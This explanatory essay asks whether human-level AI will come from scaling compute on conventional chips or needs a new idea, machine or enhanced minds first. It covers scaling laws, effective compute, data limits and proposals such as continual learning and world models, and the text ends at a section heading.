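# Will human-level AI arrive on conventional processors, or must another step come first?

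## What the question asks and where it came from

Many people expect machines to eventually do the intellectual work that humans do, but they disagree about what still stands in the way. Some think the main shortage is processing power, and that today's methods would reach human level if they ran on enough chips. Others think a central idea is missing, and that ordinary chips would run it well enough once somebody had it. A third group doubts that ordinary chips are the right thing to build a mind on, or expects that people will have to copy or improve human brains first. Much of this disagreement goes back to an argument, made in the 1980s and 1990s, that the falling price of computers could be used to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

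### Terms

Human-level AI, which many writers call AGI (artificial general intelligence) or strong AI, means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also measures intelligence by a system's output, and sets his bar at the average human. The philosopher John Searle has argued that a perfect imitation of a brain might still lack a mind, but even if he is right, that does not affect when a machine will be able to do the work.

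A conventional processor is a digital transistor chip of a kind that is now mass-produced. The term covers the main chip in a laptop, graphics chips (GPUs) and other AI accelerators, but not quantum computers or living tissue. What counts as conventional has changed over time. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff counted large parallel computers among the novel designs that AI might need, and today's graphics chips are parallel computers.

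Compute is processing power. The total for a job is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the rate in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Older writers use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Counting one instruction as one FLOP is close enough for estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer feeds the network examples and adjusts the numbers until the output improves; running the network means using the finished numbers to produce answers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described doing the two on different computers. Big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would work through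 the training material, and the makers would then copy the result into any number of robots with modest processors. Solomonoff had earlier observed that educating the first machine costs a great deal but educating the next costs very little, because its memory is a copy. An estimate of how much processing a brain does can therefore indicate roughly what it would take to run an equivalent mind, but training one could take far more.

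A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then tune for uses such as answering questions or carrying out tasks.

### Three meanings of "an intermediate step"

An intermediate step is anything that people must still discover or build before human-level AI can arrive. The claim that such a step is needed can mean three quite different things.

The most modest possibility is that an idea is missing and that conventional processors could run it. Solomonoff's candidate was a general theory of problem solving, which would have to cover learning, inventing and testing new concepts, and storing information in a form useful for solving problems. Chalmers speaks of finding the right algorithms, and in 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding them.

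A stronger claim is that human-level AI needs a different kind of machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human thought depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computation can reproduce. As Chalmers points out, this would not rule out AI, because Penrose still takes the brain to be a mechanical system. Engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes, and that device would be an AI, though not a program on a conventional processor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), considers the quantum claim implausible and assumes it is false. A weaker version of the different-machine view requires no new physics. It holds that conventional chips could do the job, but so slowly or at such expense that some other machine would achieve human-level AI first.

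Another possible step is to enhance or copy the human mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that amplifying human intelligence, through closer links between people and computers, was probably a much easier route to superhuman intellect than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Copying means whole brain emulation, which is scanning a particular brain in detail and running it as software. Emulation is hard to classify because the software might run on conventional processors, but the scanner and the neuroscience are still missing. Enhanced people might surpass human intelligence before AI does, but they are a necessary step toward AI only if ordinary researchers could not find the missing idea or machine without their help.

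Debates go wrong when people treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Showing that LLMs fail at some kind of reasoning however large they grow would be good evidence for a missing idea, but almost no evidence against silicon, since a different program on the same chips might succeed. Similarly, a convincing refutation of Penrose would leave open whether present methods are enough. Vinge cites both Penrose and Searle as critics who might prove him wrong, although only Penrose argues for a limit on what a computer could do. The claims also imply different timescales. A new idea from one laboratory could run the same week on existing machines, while a new kind of machine would need factories and genetically enhanced children would need twenty years to grow up.

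### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, put the old argument into premises and traced versions of it to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. Computer hardware will go on improving exponentially, and within several decades it will deliver cheap processing power greater than that of the human brain.
2. Once such power is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within about two decades.
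3. Therefore human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The numbers are uncertain. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk he gave with Shulman, Sandberg (2010) allowed thirty years for the software and arrived at 2070. By then, AI would also have set off an "intelligence explosion", with machines designing better machines.

The argument puts the arrival of human-level AI in the year H + L, where H is the year in which hardware that matches the brain becomes cheap and L is the number of years from then until somebody has the software. The hardware trend is evidence about H.

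An error in H changes the predicted date fairly little. Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and expected home computers of that power before 2030; Bostrom allowed for a figure up to a thousand times higher. As long as computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold error delays the date by only fifteen years. Larger errors are conceivable. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, which could leave the machines of the day short by a factor of ten billion. At the same rate of doubling, hardware would need about fifty years from 1992 to close that gap, only ten more than the majority's upper figure, though Vinge thought that in such a case the growth might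 stall first and the event might never come.

Nothing comparable constrains L. Moravec was the most confident that L was short. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his book on robots, he argued from history that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. By his account, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but small budgets kept AI programs at around 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely insect-level. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read print, recognise speech and drive cross-country. Chess programs had run on the largest machines all along, and in 1997 one beat the world champion.

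This is decent evidence that a lack of compute had held back AI research, but much weaker evidence for premise 2, because it does not show how many years should pass between having hardware that matches the brain's computing power and knowing how to use it. Even for chess, Moravec credits a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could examine.

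The other two supposed proponents held the premise loosely, if at all. Solomonoff called his general theory of problem solving "the most critical bottleneck" and thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. He allowed another five or ten years for machines that could improve themselves and read English, and a few more for one with human problem-solving ability in several fields. Together, these estimates run from the mid-1990s to the late 2040s, and none of that range comes from the price of hardware. Vinge based his forecast largely on the hardware trend, and said he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. But he also expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so that the machines would arrive only when hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

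Most critics have therefore attacked premise 2. They argue that we could have fast hardware and still not know what to run on it. Sandberg names the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Chalmers as examples. Chalmers calls software the biggest bottleneck and hardware extrapolation a poor guide, and cites Hofstadter for the same doubt and for scepticism about any forecast measured in decades. Even so, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it by 2040.

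*One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) made the objection more heatedly. Lanier argued that processors had improved exponentially while software, with a few exceptions such as speech recognition, had grown slower and more bloated. Software was also brittle, and programmers had to build on old code they could not replace. For many problems, the computation needed grows much faster than the size of the problem. He saw no sign that faster chips would overcome these difficulties "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

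Lanier's complaint is mostly about hand-written programs, and Moravec had an answer for these. He argued that learning takes over from hand-coding as computing power grows, because a program with very many settings can adjust them better than an overworked programmer can. The dispute over premise 2 is largely about how far this shift goes. If hardware only runs software, cheap hardware leaves L as uncertain as before. If hardware also helps produce software, by letting machines learn more of it and researchers try more ideas, L shrinks as compute grows. But someone still has to find a learning method that keeps improving with more compute, which hardware alone does not provide.

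### What a bottleneck is

Both sides use the word "bottleneck", and one of Lanier's examples shows what it should mean. A program that indexed the files on his laptop took an hour on an old machine. Ten years later it ran overnight on a machine that was faster in every respect, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

Suppose reading the disk takes eight hours, analysing the files takes the processor one hour, and the two happen at the same time. Doubling the processor's speed would save nothing, but doubling the connection's speed would save four hours. The connection is therefore the bottleneck, the scarce input whose increase would make the job finish sooner. The processor is necessary but not scarce. Similarly, everyone in the AI dispute can agree with Bostrom that human-level AI needs both software and hardware without agreeing on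 which is the bottleneck.

Removing one bottleneck can expose another. If reading the data takes eight hours and processing it takes one, the connection limits the speed. With a connection ten times as fast, reading takes 48 minutes and the processor becomes the limit. By Moravec's account, AI lacked sufficient hardware until at least 1990, while Vinge forecast that software would be the last thing missing. If software does come last, spare computing power will accumulate in the meantime, which is why Shulman and Sandberg expected that if human-level AI arrived late, it would arrive suddenly.

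Two inputs can also limit progress at the same time. If reading and analysing each take an hour, the owner has to speed up both to gain anything. Compute and ideas may depend on each other even more closely, because researchers test ideas by running them, and a good idea can look worthless on a machine too small for it. Money does not relieve every bottleneck. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten, since each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before.

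### The position in late 2026

In 2010 Vinge checked the argument in *The Technological Singularity* and found that hardware was still following Moravec's forecast. He expected AI to follow, and added that if it did not, the problems that remained would be "revelations in themselves". As of October 2026, the hardware half of the forecast has largely come true. A single AI accelerator performs more operations per second than Moravec estimated for the whole brain, although it costs well over the $1,000 he had in mind and its operations are not quite equivalent to the instructions he counted. Moravec also thought that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person, but companies now train models on installations that cost far more. The leading systems are LLMs on conventional processors, and they do a good deal of work that not long ago took trained people, especially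 in programming and mathematics. People disagree about whether these systems need only more of the same to do the rest.

Some people think processing power is the bottleneck. They expect LLMs or their close descendants to reach human-level AI through scaling, which means giving known methods more compute, more data and larger models, so more chips would bring the date forward. Others think today's chips are good enough but the programs still lack an important idea, in which case the date depends on a discovery that may come next year or in thirty years. A third group thinks a different kind of machine or altered minds must come first, either because even the right program would fall short on today's hardware or because nobody will write that program until there are better minds to do so.

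## The view that processing power is the bottleneck

People who think processing power is the bottleneck believe researchers already have the essential ideas, which are neural networks that learn from data and training methods that keep improving them as computing power grows. The old hardware argument left open how long after cheap hardware working software would arrive. If these people are right, the wait should be short, because training produces most of the software.

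### The case for scale

Much of the historical support for this view comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers put their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then flattens and a more general program that does far more computation overtakes theirs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. Sutton describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer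 vision, and concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

The pattern is real, but it supports less than people sometimes claim. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. Sutton's essay is also awkward for defenders of LLMs. He wanted machines that can discover as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have discovered, and a model trained on human writing contains a great many of those discoveries. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Sutton has since praised the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for his long campaign about the limitations of LLMs.

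For neural networks, the boldest claim is what the essayist Gwern called the strong scaling hypothesis. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) was a response to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with much the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had designed it to. The hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data.

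Addition shows why this might happen. A network can predict a few sums by memorising them. But the internet contains far more sums than a network could store, so the most compact way to predict them all is a general procedure for adding. Gwern suggests that reasoning, and even the ability to learn new tasks, could arise in the same way. He contrasts this strong scaling hypothesis, under which compute is the main bottleneck, with a weak one, under which researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece and each piece will then need a lot of compute. He attributed the weak hypothesis to DeepMind at the time.

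In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) used this idea to make a dated forecast. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. Between the two, training compute had grown by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, and better algorithms had added to the gain. He expected a similar jump by the end of 2027, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do the work of an AI researcher. He admitted that school ages are a loose measure of programs that pass exams but cannot yet carry out a week's project.

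Some laboratory leaders are at least as confident. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still holds the view he named "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reports that the hypothesis lists seven things that matter, including compute and the amount, quality and distribution of the data. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said that the debate over text models was over ("it is going to go to AGI"), that OpenAI was "70-80% there", and that within a couple of years AI would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

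Brockman's percentage deserves little weight. He conceded that where to draw the line is more a "vibe" than science, and his company needs investors to believe that more chips will pay off. His confidence is still some evidence, because he knows about unreleased models and outsiders don't. But The Decoder notes that other prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, think LLMs alone will not be enough.

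### What a scaling law predicts

The best quantitative evidence for the view is a regularity in how language models improve. During pretraining, a model processes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss falls as a power law when compute grows, and Gwern gives the formula for the GPT-3 family:

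L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and GPT-3 took 3,640 of them.

The exponent, −0.048, sets how fast the loss falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), which is about 0.90, whatever the starting point. On a graph with logarithmic scales this makes a straight line. Starting from GPT-3, the formula gives:

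| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 18% |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 364,000 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 29% |

The last column is e^(−L), a geometric average. A tenfold increase in compute raises it by about three percentage points at first. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. The formula must also fail eventually, because the loss it gives approaches zero as compute grows, and nobody could predict every word of every text.

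The extra compute has to go into both a bigger model and more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla model beat larger models trained on too little text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so if both grow at the same rate, ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many of each.

We cannot tell from a loss of 1.39 what a model can do, because loss is an average over all text, and most text is easy to predict. Gwern measures the error in bits per character, where random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces the error by about 3 bits. Learning always to choose correctly between "he" and "she" reduces it by less than 0.02 bits, and remembering that someone in the story died ten sentences ago reduces it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The abilities people count as intelligence may come with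 the last tiny reductions. This is a reason to keep scaling after the loss curve looks flat, but it also means that we cannot predict from the curve when a given ability will arrive. Gwern wrote that he did not know what a further 30% reduction in loss would bring.

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 60%. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that at least some apparent leaps come from scoring that gives credit only for completing the whole task.

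Both camps have therefore made wrong forecasts of abilities, though the sceptics' record is worse. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a blog post written after GPT-3's release, predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. In 2021 *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced a set of competition problems, argued that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that the problems would probably need new algorithms. Aschenbrenner notes that the best score then rose from about 5% to 50% in a year and later passed 90%. He counts this as a defeat for the doubters, but one of the techniques he credits for better mathematics is letting the model work step by step, which he classifies as an algorithmic improvement. The doubters were therefore at least partly right that new methods would be necessary, though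 wrong about how long they would take.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms can do the same job as more chips. If a new training method reaches the old level of performance with a third of the compute, it is as if the laboratory owned three times as many chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends over the past decade:

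- compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, through better hardware;
- spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year;
- the efficiency of algorithms has grown about 3 times a year.

The product of these factors is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and that other estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as 6 times a year, which would double the total. If the GPT-3 formula still applied, a year of tenfold growth would reduce the loss by about 10%.

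Better chips contribute the least to the growth, about 17%, compared with 38% from spending and 45% from algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The compute view therefore already depends on new ideas. Its proponents expect a steady supply of mostly small ones. Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs, and Aschenbrenner argues that individual discoveries look random while the long-run trend is a straight line. If the ideas stopped and the other two trends continued, physical compute would still grow 3.75-fold a year, but a tenfold increase would take 21 months instead of 11.

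Aschenbrenner adds "unhobbling", his term for changes that let people get more out of an existing model, such as giving it tools or more room to work. He thought these gains were about as large as the others, though hard to measure on the same scale. These gains also come from ideas, so the view is less about hardware than its name suggests.

### Practice and longer reasoning

For years, scaling mostly meant pretraining, but companies have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. A model produces many attempts at, say, a programming problem, an automatic test scores each one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages of training have started to match and exceed general pretraining in compute.

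Pretraining still matters because its gains multiply those of later stages. Brockman says that a better pretrained model makes every later step easier, since it starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, the laboratory has to pay for 10,000 attempts to get one success to reinforce. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in 100, the same budget yields a hundred times as many successes.

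More compute also lets a model reason for longer when someone uses it. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes' work and several million to months of it. Models in 2024 went wrong long before reaching that length. He cited an experiment with the board game Hex in which 16 times as much computation during play made up for a tenfold cut in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times as much reasoning might help about as much as 1,000 times as much pretraining. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so applying the result to language models is a guess. Still, laboratories did find ways to get better results from longer reasoning, and it is now a standard part of leading systems.

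In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, named three foundations for AGI: transformers (the network design behind LLMs), scaled pretraining, and reasoning. All three exist, so he thinks the rest is development. A critic could answer that the list would have had two items in 2020, and that calling it complete then would have been wrong.

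The newer kinds of scaling also have weaker evidence behind them. As Dwarkesh Patel said to Amodei, no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning is comparable to the one for pretraining. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can tell success from failure. Brockman acknowledges that laboratories have become good at training for tasks they can measure, and that a poem is much harder to grade than a proof. OpenAI addresses this by having AI models grade open-ended work against written criteria. This extends the method to more tasks, but the training can only be as good as the grader's judgement.

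### Running out of text

Pretraining's demand for text is growing much faster than the supply of good text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Aschenbrenner reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large public scrape of the web came to about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. If physical compute grows about fourfold a year and laboratories split it evenly between bigger models and more text, demand for text doubles every year, so it would grow from 15 trillion tokens to 30 trillion in a year. Laboratories can reuse text, but Aschenbrenner cites research finding that the benefit falls rapidly to nothing after about sixteen passes, which would allow at most four more doublings.

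Proponents usually reply that compute can produce training data. Models trained naively on their own output stop improving or even get worse. But a laboratory can let a model reason at length, keep only the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on those. The precedent is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which began by imitating expert human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. Simulated workplaces and programming environments can provide similar practice, and more compute lets them produce more data. If this works broadly, the shortage of text increases the need for compute.

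Reinforcement learning clearly works for games, and mathematics and programming also offer reliable checks. For a legal strategy or a business plan, it may take years to find out whether it worked. Aschenbrenner admitted in 2024 that the existing approach would run out "without something new", and that there was a very real chance of a stall. Large-scale reinforcement learning has since provided much of what was missing. This supports his optimism, but it also shows that for a while the scarce input was a method rather than processing power.

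### Money and power

Spending cannot grow 2.5 times a year for long, because it would rise nearly a hundredfold in five years. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest AI companies are already committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a hundred times that would be a large part of the world economy. Investors would have to see revenue long before spending reached that level. Although Amodei has great faith in compute, he told Patel that Anthropic spends more cautiously than its rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

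Defenders have two replies. First, AI that does valuable work earns money to buy more chips, so budgets can grow as AI becomes more capable. Second, even if spending stayed level, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, or by ten roughly every eighteen months. Progress toward human-level AI would then slow but not stop, provided that research stayed as productive without growing budgets.

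Physical limits could slow growth sooner. Data centres need electricity, land and water, and funding alone does not guarantee enough of them. Genewein and colleagues warn that without new hardware or better connections between chips, adding chips could bring diminishing returns, because chips would spend their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Even so, they think growth might continue without a major blocker until at least the end of the decade, for a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and they point to the gigawatt-scale sites that companies are building. By the GPT-3 formula, a thousandfold gain would lower the loss by 28%.

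### Diminishing returns

The scaling law describes diminishing returns, since each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Defenders reply that compute has been growing exponentially, which makes progress fairly steady over time. Whether that is fast enough depends on how abilities respond to added compute. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes: progress is slow and steady if each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, but exponential if ability rises in proportion to effective compute. They think the recent acceleration on many tests points to something faster than slow and steady progress, but they do not claim to know which path progress will follow.

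Marcus objects that scaling laws are only empirical observations, like Moore's law, which he thinks ran out. As evidence, he cited two disappointing releases from 2025, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. He is right that no theory guarantees the trend, but two disappointing releases are weak evidence that it has ended. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, though it profiles researchers who left large laboratories because they expect scaling to fall short. The two sides can agree on more than it seems. McGrew, for example, expected pretraining to reach diminishing returns in 2025 and still thought the way to AGI was open.

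Small ideas may also become harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI algorithms follow the same course, tripling their efficiency every year will take more and more people and experiments. One reply is that AI will do the research, and that a little over a year of growth in effective compute is enough to run 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher. But this assumes an AI that can already do research about as well as a person, so it doesn't explain how the first one gets built. Weaker AI research assistants could help before then, as long as they save more effort than the harder problems add.

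## The view that an idea is missing but ordinary chips will do

Even people who think processing power is the bottleneck count on a steady supply of small ideas. Others think human-level AI needs a much bigger idea, which could run on the chips already in data centres, or perhaps even in gaming computers. They think that until somebody finds it, more chips will make LLMs better without bringing human-level AI much closer.

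The transformer is a precedent for an idea of this kind. Before 2017 many of the best language programs were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer displaced them, and it ran on the same graphics chips. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that another architecture remains to be found, with as big a gain over transformers as transformers had over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, calls this a significant retreat, since fourteen months earlier Altman had claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman could believe that a much better architecture exists and also that transformers would eventually reach human level, at greater cost. His bet supports the missing-idea view only if the new architecture is necessary for human-level AI, or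 at least so much better that it gets there first.

### Extending the method or replacing it

The current method is to pretrain a model, tune it further, and then let it use tools and reason for longer when answering. The model's parameters stay fixed after tuning. Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that this method is not enough for human-level AGI. They cite no survey, but they work at Google DeepMind, which is spending heavily on the method, so their admission is somewhat more credible.

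They divide the possible remedies into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions are additions to leading models that many researchers are already pursuing, such as much longer memory, learning that continues after training, and more reliable decision-making in changing situations. They think some of these will be necessary for human-level AGI. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of adjusting a network's parameters. They expect paradigm shifts mainly if evolutions stop producing progress, and consider them nearly impossible to predict.

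The boundary between shifts and evolutions is blurry, partly because it depends on how many people are working on an idea. World models, which predict how a situation will develop, appear on both sides, with explicit ones among the possible shifts and robust internal ones among the evolutions. Some of the possible shifts, such as analog computing, would also need a different machine. Still, the consensus is less damaging to the compute view than it sounds, because if the missing pieces are evolutions, researchers may find them through routine work on LLMs, and chips could still determine how fast AI advances.

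### Learning after training

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026) that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates are continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context (the text a model is working from), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He accepted that scaling existing ideas might provide these, but when pressed he leaned towards thinking that something new is needed.

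Suppose an accounting firm uses an LLM that lacks continual learning, and on Monday the LLM detects that one client records refunds in an odd way. Its parameters do not change, so on Tuesday it can use this information only if some other program puts a note in its context. A human employee would have learned it, and after a year would have learned thousands of such things and how they fit together.

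The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its own experience. Unfortunately, training on new material changes parameters that old skills also depend on, and the old skills can deteriorate badly, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere proposed adding a penalty during the new training:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

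Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its value after the old training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old skill depends on that parameter. The constant λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Parameters that matter a lot to old skills stay near their old values, while the rest are free to change. But every new skill restricts more parameters, so the method does not easily extend to a lifetime of learning. Hassabis says that a technique for really changing the model over time "has not been cracked yet".

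Giving the model a longer context is an alternative, but it takes a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Genewein and colleagues mention newer designs, such as Mamba, in which computation grows only in proportion to length. Hassabis would prefer a model that stores only what is important, as he thinks the brain does.

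Hassabis is sure that large pretrained models will be a key component of AGI. His only question is whether they will be enough on their own. He hopes to combine them with the ability of DeepMind's game-playing programs to learn from their own play, although he admits that games are much easier than the real world.

Hassabis also sets an unusually high bar for AGI. He means a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity or a new genre of art, and he puts it five to ten years away. An AI could do nearly all the intellectual work of a capable human long before it matched Einstein, so his view doesn't support the claim that human-level AI in this more modest sense needs a breakthrough.

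### Predicting what will happen

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, disagrees with Hassabis about LLMs, which he regards as a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. He thinks the missing idea is a world model, learned largely from video and other sensory data, with which a machine could predict the results of its actions before taking them.

Predicting every detail of a video is wasteful. If a camera films a car driving past a tree, nobody can predict how every leaf will move or needs to. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, to avoid this problem. One network turns the present scene into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a second does the same for the later scene. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second list from the first, and training reduces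 the distance between the predicted list and the actual one. Because JEPA predicts representations rather than pixels, the representations can leave out how the leaves move while keeping information about the car.

If the first two networks gave the same list for every scene, the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. Designers have to prevent this, for example by penalising lists that vary too little from scene to scene. With a working model, a machine can plan by trying out many sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing the one predicted to end closest to its goal.

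In 2025 Meta trained a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements for a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in its training data. This is good evidence that the method works for short physical tasks, but the system is far from being able to write a legal argument, which LLMs already do fairly well. Hassabis also values world models, but he points to video generators, which do produce every pixel, as steps towards them. So a person can think that AI needs a world model without accepting LeCun's account of how to build it.

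Sutton's objection to LLMs is that they learn what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. He wants AI to learn from experience, by trial and error, for as long as it operates. The method he is best known for, temporal-difference learning, shows how a program can do this without a teacher. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will go from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it adjusts the old estimate:

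V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α controls the size of the adjustment, and γ controls the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and after the next exchange of moves it estimates 70%. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no reward until the game ends, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%, so it learns before the game is over.

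Laboratories already use reinforcement learning on LLMs, but they mostly train on prepared tasks and then freeze the model. Sutton wants the learning never to stop, and he also thinks that starting from human text is a mistake. His demand for continual learning is similar to Hassabis's, but rejecting human text is much more radical and has less evidence behind it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, did learn board games without human examples, but it could quickly play millions of games, whereas nobody can start a million companies to find out which decisions work.

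### Generalising from little

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the central problem is generalisation, which means applying what one has learned to new cases. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at programming contests by practising for 10,000 hours. A second student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career. Developers train models like the first student, but with even more practice. A teenager learns to drive in perhaps ten hours, without anyone scoring each action.

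Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research is now the way forward again. He notes that the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 ran on two graphics chips, and that the early transformer experiments used no more than 64. A laboratory may therefore need substantial computing power to test an idea, but not necessarily the most in the world. However, Sutskever has not said publicly what his idea is, so outsiders cannot evaluate it, though they can check his account of what is wrong with current models against how those models perform.

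Marcus's diagnosis is similar, but he also proposes a solution, which is to combine neural networks with symbols. Symbols let a program state a rule that applies to anything. In an experiment he described in the 1990s, a simple network learned to copy binary numbers but trained only on even ones, which end in 0. When it later saw a number ending in 1, it still produced 0 as the last digit, because its training had included no example in which that digit should be 1. A person would probably infer the rule "the output is the same as the input", which contains a variable, and apply it to odd numbers too.

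A neuro-symbolic system uses networks for perception and hunches, and symbols for rules, facts and logical steps. Hassabis counts AlphaGo, which combines learning and search, as such a hybrid. Today's LLMs can also write a short program that uses variables and have an ordinary computer run it. Marcus can count this as support for his view. Defenders of scaling can reply that the networks learned to write such programs without anyone building in a symbolic reasoner. Since both sides can claim the same systems, the success of hybrids does little to settle whether an idea is missing.

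### The argument from the brain

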